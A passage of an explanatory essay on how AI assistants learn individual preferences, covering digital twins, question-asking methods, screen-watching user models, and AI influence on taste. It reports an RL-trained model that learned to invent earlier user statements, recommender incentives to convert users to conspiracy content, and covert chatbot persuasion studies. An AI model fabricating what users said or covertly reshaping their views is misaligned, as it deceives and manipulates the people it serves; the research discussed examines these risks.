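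This matters for anyone hoping to survey twins instead of people. If the twins' predictions correlate with people's answers at ρ after this subtraction, they reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². For a study that recruited only 90% of its planned participants, making up for the missing tenth would require ρ² of at least 0.1, or a correlation of at least 0.32. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, so even an unlimited number of twins could not have made up for the missing participants.

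Those experiments may be too hard a test, since a one-off reaction to the wording of a puzzle might be mostly chance, and personality data would do little to predict it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an easier test, about how much American Democrats and Republicans think the other party dislikes and dehumanises them. A person's party is directly relevant to that question, and the researchers could also compare older models with newer ones.

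| Model | Average error in group differences | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 |

The newer GPT model halved the error in predicted differences between groups but was hardly better at telling individuals apart, and the newer Qwen model was slightly worse at that. Fuller descriptions of each person helped some models predict group differences and made others worse. On this evidence, language models are improving faster at predicting averages than at modeling individuals.

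A better estimate of average preferences still helps an assistant avoid mistakes that come from misjudging people in general. But it does little for people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

### Predicting one person's verdict on AI replies

Most of these tests use survey answers, so they are a poor guide to how well a twin would choose a novel or a wedding speech. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested something closer to such choices by predicting individuals' verdicts on chatbot replies. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements, choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two replies or saying they were neutral. Software recorded their clicks and how long they looked at each part of the screen. Afterwards they watched a replay and explained their reasoning aloud.

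The researchers showed four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) between one and eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and asked them to predict others. The best setup they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken reasons, correctly predicted 58.1% of verdicts on harm and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% without examples.

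These gains are probably too high, because the researchers picked that setup from 64 after comparing their results on the same test questions. Across all 64, the average gains were 2.8 points for harm and 1.4 for helpfulness. The examples contained some personal information, since replacing them with another annotator's examples reduced accuracy by about three points for harm and four for helpfulness.

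The most telling comparison is with a simple program that always predicts each annotator's most frequent verdict. He and colleagues found that their method was not significantly better than this program for either kind of judgement. Much of what a few examples revealed about an annotator may therefore have been how they tend to answer rather than what they thought of the replies. Annotators who often answered "neutral" on one task also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73).

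He and colleagues argue that the method nevertheless captures individual taste, because it correctly predicted 36% to 37% of the verdicts where an annotator disagreed with the majority, while a program that follows the majority would get all of those wrong. But guessing at random among the three verdicts would get 33% right, so the advantage is slight. Similarly, Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting personal weights to people's choices between replies brought no gain over shared weights. The annotators never judged the same pair twice, so nobody knows how consistent their personal preferences were.

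Adding annotators' spoken reasons improved predictions, by about four points for helpfulness, but adding records of their clicks and reading time usually made predictions worse. A reason can help predict someone's next choice even if it wasn't the true cause of the last one, so this result is compatible with the experiments in which people sincerely explained choices they had not made. For example, someone who says they rejected a reply because it was long may be wrong about that and still reject long replies in future. These annotators also gave their reasons after choosing, which avoids the effect that worsened the students' choice of posters. But explaining a judgement took about five times as long as recording the clicks.

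### One reader's choice of articles

Every's *Has AI Gotten Good Enough to Predict My Taste?* (2025) describes a small test of taste itself. The entrepreneur Edmar Ferriera collected six months of personal reading data from a reading app and from Hacker News, a site where readers vote for links, mostly about technology. GPT-4.1 had to predict which links Ferriera had voted for and which articles Ferriera had read after saving them in the app.

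| | Nothing about the reader | With a description of the reader's taste | After automatic tuning of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News links | 65.5% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Saved articles | 52.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

The first column fits what Hönekopp found about faces. General knowledge of what interests people helped somewhat on Hacker News, where good and dull articles appear together, but it did little better than chance among articles Ferriera had already thought worth saving. The description of Ferriera's taste made the most difference there.

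The size of that difference is doubtful because Ferriera used ChatGPT to write the description from all the saved articles they had liked, apparently including those in the test, so the model may have had some of the answers. The Hacker News result is more trustworthy because the description did not draw on those votes. When the model had to choose the better of two Hacker News links, it was right 58.7% of the time without the description and 77.3% with it, and tuning the prompt raised this to 80.9%. With pairs of saved articles, even the tuned prompt was right only 62.9% of the time.

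The test covers only one reader, who has well-defined interests, and it doesn't compare the model with the obvious average, the number of votes each link received from everyone else. Still, a single description improved predictions far more than 500 survey answers did for the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies, most likely because it described what the model had to predict. Someone who wants an assistant to choose articles would do better to tell it what they like to read than to take a personality test.

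### A bank's personalised offers

Tests like these don't measure whether twins are useful in practice. According to Market Business News, a September 2026 working paper by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School reports two field experiments with about 330,000 customers of a bank. The bank used its existing models to help select customers to be offered a credit card or asked to move their salary to the bank. For some of these customers, digital twins built from account and spending data then helped choose how to present the offer. The rest received the bank's usual messages.

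Personalised messages raised the number of customers who took the credit card by 6% and the number who moved their salary by 25%. These are relative increases, so if 20 customers in 1,000 would have moved their salary anyway, a 25% increase raises that to 25. The credit card result was only marginally significant.

We can't tell from the experiment how much the twins contributed, because the personalised group also received more varied messages. Variety alone might explain some of the gain, if customers tire of seeing the same wording. Sending a third group equally varied messages chosen at random would have separated the two effects. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors, so it has an interest in the result.

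The outcome also records what customers chose rather than what they wanted. A message could bring in the same number of new cards by telling people about a card that suits them or by using the wording they are least able to resist. Market Business News recommends that companies testing such systems also count complaints and returns, which would help distinguish these cases.

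## What a model learns by asking and what it learns by watching

A digital twin works from the data its developer has collected. An assistant in daily use can get more by asking its user questions or by collecting passive data (records of what people do anyway, such as messages, purchases and screen activity). Answering questions takes up the user's time, and the answers depend partly on how the questions are worded. Passive data takes almost no effort from the user, but it shows what people do, which is not always what they want.

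### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two hotels for the couple going to Portugal. It is 80% sure that they would want the one by the beach, and they would pay €50 to avoid ending up in the wrong one. If it books the beach hotel without asking, its expected loss is 0.2 × 50, or €10. If an interruption bothers them about as much as losing €2, and their answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask. If it is 97% sure, the expected loss is only €1.50 and it should just book. In general, it should ask if

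probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Given these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. Gwern's proposal, in which an assistant asks when several copies of its model disagree, accounts only for the probability of a mistake. The copies could be evenly split over which brand of salt to buy, but the choice matters too little to justify interrupting anyone.

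The rule changes if the answer might be wrong. If the couple misreport their preference 10% of the time, following their answer leaves a 10% chance of a mistake, so asking saves €5 rather than €10. If they misreport it 20% of the time, asking saves nothing, because an answer that contradicts the assistant's guess would only bring the odds to 50:50 and give it no reason to change the booking. An answer with that error rate still carries about 0.18 bits of information, but information is worth paying for only if it could change what the assistant does.

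An answer can also be useful more than once. If the couple's reply would settle 20 later bookings that nobody checks, even a 3% chance of a mistake means an expected loss of €30, and the assistant should ask after all. It therefore has good reason to ask more in its first week than in its tenth.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, builds this reasoning into the AI's objective. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches someone act and infers the goal that would explain their actions. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Because the robot accounts for its uncertainty about the goal, it has a reason to ask, watch and accept correction. If it were certain of the goal, it would expect no loss from acting without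 asking, so it would never ask.

The framework assumes that the human has a definite goal and knows what it is. If someone instead forms a preference while answering the robot's question, the question partly sets the goal.

### Interviews by a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model learns more by interviewing people than by reading their instructions. They call the interview method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the conversation so far, then writes the next question. It asks open questions in one version, yes-or-no questions in another, and in a third it makes up examples for the person to judge.

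The researchers tested how well GPT-4 could predict which of 16 articles someone would like, in which of 28 situations they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. They recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes with one method of conveying their preferences. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for one of the tasks, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of each judgement from what the person had told it.

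Open questions beat written instructions and labelled examples for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written instructions for the bread. People found the interviews no more tiring than writing instructions, and often less so. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Li and colleagues give the example of a reader who writes that they like science and dislike finance, and mentions reading about tennis only when asked about hobbies.

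Questions that bring up new considerations might also change people's preferences. The share of people who answered "yes" to each test question was generally similar whether they had been interviewed or had written instructions. This suggests that the interviews didn't systematically shift answers, but individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the averages. The email task is also mostly about what people know, so only the article task tests taste in the usual sense.

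### Learning which preferences go together

GATE leaves the choice of questions to the language model's judgement. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, calculate which question to ask instead. Their method, CAPE, is for users about whom the assistant has no data, and it learns how they want a reply written. It works as follows:

1. Collect complete preference profiles from many users. Each one records how much a user cares about features such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples.
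2. Fit a simple statistical model of which preferences go together.
3. For a new user, start from what the model expects of people in general.
4. Ask about the feature whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.
5. Use the answer to update the predictions for every feature, including those not asked about, and choose the next question.
6. After five questions, give the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

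To illustrate step 5, suppose 60% of readers are casual and 40% are formal. A chatty tone appeals to 90% of casual readers and 20% of formal ones, while formal definitions appeal to 10% of casual readers and 85% of formal ones. Before any questions, the chance that a new reader wants definitions is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 40%. If the reader says they dislike a chatty tone, the chance that they are formal rises from 40% to 84%. The chance that they want definitions then rises to 73%, even though the reader hasn't mentioned definitions.

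Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four kinds of question. They scored replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions averaged 68.5. That model needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions to match CAPE.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
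|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

In the third row, a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5 overall, better than reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Selecting the questions carefully added even less, since five selected questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's success therefore comes from its prior, which is consistent with the second view.

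The model trained by reinforcement learning did badly because it was rewarded only for its final reply, and that reward did not show which questions had helped. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions. Asking questions can also make an untrained model's replies worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences produced replies that suited the user less than a generic reply.

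A language model simulated the users in these tests. Human judges had checked that the simulation was realistic, but the simulated users had fixed preferences and reported them consistently. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users are noisier, and that their method does not help people form preferences they have not yet considered. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When the researchers tried a more talkative version, the model trained by reinforcement learning learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them.

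Adaptive questioning looks less impressive when tested on real answers. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) used responses from the World Values Survey. A language model first estimated how each of 2,058 personas, based on the people in Twin-2K-500, would answer every question. The system then treated each new person as a mixture of these personas, gave more weight to those whose predicted answers matched the person's own, and used the weighted mixture to predict the person's answers to five other questions.

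Each question had four possible answers. After five well-chosen questions, the model gave a person's actual answer a typical probability of 36.1%, compared with 35.6% after five random questions. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published error scores.) With 20 questions, a list that was the same for everyone reached 37.6%, while questions adapted to each person's answers reached 36.8%. Asking all 86 available questions gave 36.9%. Wang and colleagues think the adaptive method can settle too early on the wrong personas and then choose questions that refine the mistake. If so, an assistant should occasionally ask a question that seems unnecessary given its current picture of the user.

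### Finding a preference nobody mentioned

An assistant also has to find out which topics to ask about. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated user a request, such as advice on restaurants in Mumbai, and up to three hidden preferences. Four small language models from 2023 and 2024 could each ask the user up to ten questions. A model succeeded if its answer satisfied every hidden preference.

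The Mumbai user avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini found this preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions, after asking about cuisines and the type of restaurant. After the user expressed interest in Indian food, Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, then dishes from one region, then festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

Developers can train a model to ask general questions before specific ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) took complete descriptions of people's taste in films and deleted one detail at a time, starting with the most specific. They then trained a model to ask the question that would recover each deleted detail. Because they deleted the most general details last, such as favourite genres, the model learned to ask about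 those first.

In Tsaknakis and colleagues' test, the models' success depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, every model satisfied the user about 90% of the time in medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time in shopping. Their most common errors were contradicting a preference they had already found or applying it only in part, which asking better questions would not fix.

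The models did much better when the user could react to a draft. In a text summarisation task, two of the models satisfied the user in 64% to 80% of cases when the user only answered questions, and in 80% to 100% when the user could also comment on a draft after each question. Tsaknakis and colleagues regard such active users as unrealistic, and these simulated users had a list of their preferences to check the draft against. Still, people often recognise what they want even when they can't describe it, so an assistant that shows a rough itinerary and asks what to change may learn more than one that asks ten questions first.

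### Whether deeper questions reveal more

Asking people about their regrets should reveal more about them than asking about their last trip to the zoo. Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues found some support for this in *How do we get to know someone?* In their study, 185 people rated 235 conversational questions, and the ratings mostly followed a single scale from small talk to deep questions. Another 188 people then wrote answers to three questions of each kind, spending at least two minutes on each, and described their own personality on standard scales. A language model predicted these self-descriptions more accurately when it had the written answers, and answers to deep questions helped more than answers to small talk.

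*Asking the right questions?*, a follow-up by Brockbank, Dee and colleagues using live conversation, did not find the same advantage. Pairs of strangers chatted by text for ten minutes, then each person predicted how the other had described their own personality. Some pairs discussed deep questions, some discussed small-talk questions, and some talked freely after being told only to get to know each other. The average error was 32 to 33 points on a 100-point scale in all three groups. Only free conversation clearly improved on guessing what a typical person would say, with an estimated 98% probability of improvement, compared with 67% for small talk and 31% for deep questions.

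Strangers may not want to discuss their regrets after two minutes. People whose partners wrote more made better predictions, which suggests that a deep question helps only if it gets a full answer. The free conversations also had about 50% more messages than the others, and people could follow up on whatever seemed interesting. An assistant might get franker answers than a stranger, or more guarded ones if the user worries about who will read them. Both studies measured personality, so they are only indirect evidence about taste.

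### Learning from the screen

An ambitious use of passive data is to let a model watch everything someone does on their computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots, emails or notifications into plain statements about the user. Each statement has a confidence score and a rating of how quickly it will go out of date. The rating separates statements that stay true for years, such as "is a PhD student", from those that may be false within hours, such as "is debugging a memory leak".

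When new evidence comes in, the system searches for related statements and revises them. In one example, it infers with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After observing the user send ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it combines the two observations into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. An assistant can act on such statements without being asked. After one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, the assistant found a place to rent a suit within his budget.

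Eighteen people tested the system on their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The system's confidence scores had a Brier error of 0.17, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have produced an error of 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. So the system's scores were only slightly better overall than using one well-chosen number for every statement, partly because they were often too low.

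Accuracy is also a weak test here because a true statement can be trivial. For example, one correct statement was that a participant found notifications from Academia.edu annoying. A simpler version of the system that did not revisit earlier emails was about as accurate (74%), though people preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. The study did not test whether knowing that someone "values convenience" helps predict which of two hotels they would pick. Shaikh and colleagues also ran the assistant on five people's screens for five days. Participants found a meaningful number of its suggestions useful, and two asked to keep using it.

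Learning by watching takes none of the user's time, but a model can misread the user or record things the user wants left out. One participant had received a phishing email, and the system confidently inferred that the participant was interested in its contents. Other models put too much weight on one hobby or a recent purchase. Participants thought the system should not have recorded seven of the 180 statements, including some that named their friends.

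### What routine does not show

*Guardian Angels* lists passive data collection among the causes of chatbots' disappointing results and proposes that assistants question their users instead. One reason to agree is that daily life is repetitive. Someone who buys the same sandwich every working day provides 250 records a year, but those after the first few weeks add almost nothing, and none of them show what the person would order at an anniversary dinner.

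The choices people most want help with are often ones they rarely make. If someone plans a big holiday once every five years, an assistant that has been watching for a year has probably never seen them do it. The assistant can instead ask about a choice they haven't faced yet, such as whether they would give up a day at the beach to see a cathedral. But people then have to imagine the situation, and their answers may depend heavily on how the assistant describes it.

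Routine can also reflect what was available instead of what someone likes. A person who takes the bus every day may enjoy it, or may not be able to afford a car. An assistant that watched for longer would get better at predicting whether they will take the bus tomorrow, without learning why.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem remains even with unlimited observation. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, records what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

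p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a man called Leo never buys crisps at the supermarket but always eats them if there are some in the cupboard at home. At least four explanations fit this behaviour perfectly:

| What Leo wants | How he acts | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he does in each place | Always does what he wants | Change nothing |
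| To avoid crisps | Gives in when they are within reach | Keep crisps out of the house |
| To buy crisps but never eat them | Always does the opposite of what he wants | Buy crisps and stop him eating them |
| Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits | Anything |

Leo's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the second explanation, though most people would choose it. Watching him for another ten years would not help, because all four explanations predict the same actions. The theorem assumes that the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Its one-line proof is that, for any behaviour and any set of wants, there is a planner that ignores the wants and produces that behaviour.

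Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by using Occam's razor, which means choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce Leo's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "He wants whatever he does", "he always does the opposite of what he wants" and "he wants nothing" each add only a few words to that description, so these strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

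The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases Leo has and how strong they are. Ariely and colleagues' experiment with social security digits shows how detailed this can get, since the arbitrary digits influenced the prices people offered for some products more than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of nearly the same length, so simplicity can't even rule out that someone wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want. These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

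The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, because what they say is part of their behaviour. If Leo says, "I wish I ate fewer crisps," an observer who thinks he always says the opposite of what he means will conclude that he wants to eat more. His statement helps an assistant only if it already assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

### Assumptions that help

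People understand each other's mistakes well enough to run a household together, so they must rely on beliefs as well as observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake.

AI developers already make one such assumption when they use the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every mistake as random. This works well for slips of the finger. But Leo's mistake is systematic, so a reward model trained on his choices during evenings at home would mistakenly give crisps a high score.

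A more promising assumption is that people make certain known kinds of mistakes, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that uses this approach to infer a person's biases and preferences together. In Leo's case, this assumption would favour the second explanation, because giving in to temptation is more common than always doing the opposite of what one wants. The assistant could also take Leo's regrets as evidence of a mistake, and trust what he decides in the supermarket more than what he does late at night. Each of these assumptions can be wrong about a particular person. For example, someone who complains about eating crisps may only be making conversation.

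Language models may have learned many of these assumptions from human writing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A standard statistical model could attribute the choice to any difference between the two, including their alphabetical order. A language model asked to explain the choice will suggest smaller classes or the liberal arts curriculum. This common sense is useful, but it is about the average person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An assistant therefore needs a way to find out when its assumptions don't fit its user.

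### Letting people correct the model

One way is to let users read and change what the model has inferred. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing between many pairs of films, and condensed these into ten qualities such as humour, action and emotional depth. They did the same for moral dilemmas. In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between films or between ways of handling a dilemma. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences. Some could keep or remove each inference, and others could move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip something to loving it.

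A model limited to the ten qualities predicted people's other choices more accurately than one limited to ten random combinations of features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows the further gain from people's corrections.

| | Keep or remove | Five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +2.6 points |

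Corrections helped most when the model had observed only a few choices, and helped less as it observed more. This suggests that corrections mainly teach a model faster what it could also learn by watching someone choose.

However, participants in every group preferred the profile that included their corrections, including the group where the corrections did not improve predictions about films. One explanation is that people like a profile they have helped to write, whether or not it is accurate. Another is that they were describing the kind of viewer they would like to be. If so, predicting their next choice is the wrong test. Leo could likewise correct "loves crisps" to "wants to avoid crisps", which would make the model worse at predicting what he eats in the evenings but better at doing his shopping. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because they did not check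 whether people were happier with what the corrected model chose for them.

People may also approve wrong inferences about their preferences, much as most participants in the experiment with swapped photographs defended choices they had not made. A user who reads "prefers quiet hotels" may agree because it sounds plausible, and then start to believe it. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking what the user wants before showing its guess.

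Checking inferences also takes time, and a system that watches a screen all day may produce thousands of them. As with asking questions, an assistant should show its user the inferences that are uncertain and would cause serious problems if wrong. It can leave trivial ones, such as those about ice cream recipes, for the user to look up if they want to.

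## What happens to people's tastes when AI acts on predictions of them

A wrong prediction in a survey test only lowers the model's score, but an assistant that acts on a wrong prediction also changes the evidence it will learn from. If it wrongly predicts that someone dislikes comedies, it stops offering them and never gets the reaction that would have corrected it. This creates a feedback loop in which the assistant offers what fits its prediction, then learns from choices that its own selection has shaped.

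### How a slight lean grows

Suppose an assistant picks a film for Priya every Friday. She enjoys 70% of thrillers and 90% of comedies, but the assistant doesn't know this. It estimates her chance of enjoying a genre as

(films enjoyed + 1) / (films shown + 2)

Both genres therefore start at 50%. The assistant always shows the genre with the higher estimate and sticks with the current one if they tie. It happens to start with a thriller, which Priya enjoys. The estimate for thrillers rises to 67% and comedies stay at 50%, so she gets another thriller the next week.

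The assistant will switch to comedies only once Priya has disliked more thrillers than she has enjoyed. The chance of that ever happening is (0.3/0.7)², or 18%, so there is an 82% chance that she will never see a comedy. After a year, her record will probably contain 52 thrillers and no comedies. Nothing in the data will look wrong, because the assistant expects her to enjoy about 70% of thrillers and she does.

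Deliberate exploration breaks the loop. Suppose the assistant shows the lower-rated genre one Friday in ten. Priya has an 81% chance of enjoying both of the first two comedies, which would raise the estimate for comedies to 75%. That is probably higher than the estimate for thrillers, in which case comedies become the default after about 20 weeks. Without exploration, the mistake would deprive her of about ten enjoyable evenings a year. If she enjoyed only half of all comedies, exploring would deprive her of about one.

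Exploration is harder when there are more options. If the assistant explored on one Friday in ten, it would take about 19 years to try 100 neglected genres once each. It would have to use its prior to decide which genres are worth trying, or ask Priya, which takes less of her time than watching a bad film.

Exploration also works only if Priya's taste stays the same in the meantime. After a year of thrillers, she may have favourite directors and find the first comedy slow. The assistant would then correctly conclude that she prefers thrillers, but she would prefer them partly because of what it had shown her.

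### What agents pick for people

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, tested how an AI agent's choices differ from a person's own. They collected 110 pages that each of 1,000 American Facebook users had chosen to follow. They described each person to GPT-4o using ten of those pages, the person's age and gender, and a summary of their status updates. They split the other 100 pages into 50 pairs, and GPT-4o chose the page in each pair that it predicted the person would prefer. A generic agent chose from the same pairs without any information about the person. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random. Because the person followed both pages, the random picks are a fair sample of their taste.

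Both agents favoured popular pages, which made different people's selections more alike. The effect was 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. But the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic one. These effects are small, and random selection is a demanding baseline because an agent with any consistent leaning will tend to produce a narrower selection.

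A second study compared agents' choices with people's actual choices. The 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and picked at least ten items from each. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person. The table shows, in standard deviations, how its selections differed from the person's own.

| What the agent knew | How it picked | How unusual the items were | Variety of content | Variety of genres |
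|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Summary of the person's ChatGPT history | All at once | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Summary of the person's ChatGPT history | One at a time | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| The person's own picks | All at once | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| The person's own picks | One at a time | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

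The generic agent recommended a varied set of popular items, but the set was much the same for everybody. The agent that knew a person's chat history kept recommendations distinct from person to person. It picked more unusual items than the person had chosen, though their content was slightly less varied.

The last row is closest to the loop in Priya's example, because the agent added each item it picked to the list of things the person liked before picking the next. Its selections were by far the narrowest. Feedback is probably not the only reason. The generic agent received no feedback, but its range of genres also shrank when it picked one item at a time, presumably because it couldn't balance its selections without seeing its earlier picks. Another possible reason is that the agents in the last two rows had to avoid everything the person had already chosen.

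The order in which people browsed the catalogue made much less difference. Some participants saw the items sorted by a language model's predictions of how much they would like each one, and their final picks were about as varied as those of participants who saw a random order. This suggests that people's choices keep most of their variety when they can see all the options and choose for themselves. It is weaker evidence about a service with a million songs, where users see only a small part of the catalogue.

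Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an agent explores. The right setting would differ between people, and the agents were poor at inferring it. People who chose more varied items generally didn't get more varied selections, except from agents that had seen their actual picks. Both studies measured what agents would select, but neither had people watch or read the selections, so they can't show how a year of them would affect someone's taste.

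### Which version of the person to serve

If an assistant's choices change what Priya likes, the assistant has to serve either her earlier preference for comedies or her current one for thrillers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They use a separate reward function, R_θ, for each state of mind θ a person could be in, rather than one per person, and the AI's actions affect which state comes next. Two versions of a person can then give the same action opposite scores.

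In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first theory −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total after three is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind who cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average rating after changing the person than it could by leaving them as they are, then changing them raises its total rating over a long enough period. A gain of one point a day, for instance, makes up for an initial loss of 100 points after 100 days. Designing the system to maximize only short-term ratings removes this incentive but creates others, such as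 an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the next click and loses the user's trust only later.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count:

| Whose ratings count | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections the person had along the way |
| The person's at the start | Holds the person to preferences they may outgrow |
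| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person develop further than they would have alone |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Those of one version singled out as correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
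| Every version's, so the AI acts only if none would rather it did nothing | Often allows no action at all |

An AI that serves people's initial preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them, but it can still stop people from changing their own minds. If someone already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned their preferences, it would keep them believing and pull them back if they began to have doubts. Retraining the AI on their latest ratings might not help, because a believer would still ask for conspiracy content.

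This rule can also push someone away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his original wishes count.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It guarantees that no version of the person ends up worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the AI has to leave him alone, because one version of him always wants the conspiracy theories and the other never does.

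In all these examples, the AI knows every version's preferences exactly, so better prediction can't solve the problem. This limits what we can expect from the second view.

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a change is good either. The numbers in the conspiracy theory example would also fit Ana's winter of free jazz, when she disliked the first records and came to love later ones. The main difference is that Ana asked for the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't let people rate the change itself, and suggest that adding this might help. It probably would for taste, because an assistant can ask someone whether they want to broaden their taste in films or stick to what they know. But people can't approve or reject a change they don't notice, so it matters how much an assistant can influence them without anyone noticing.

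### How strong the influence is

The best evidence on slow, covert influence comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

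Other studies also find that open persuasion is powerful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of such effects outside studies. A plausible reason, offered by Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation.

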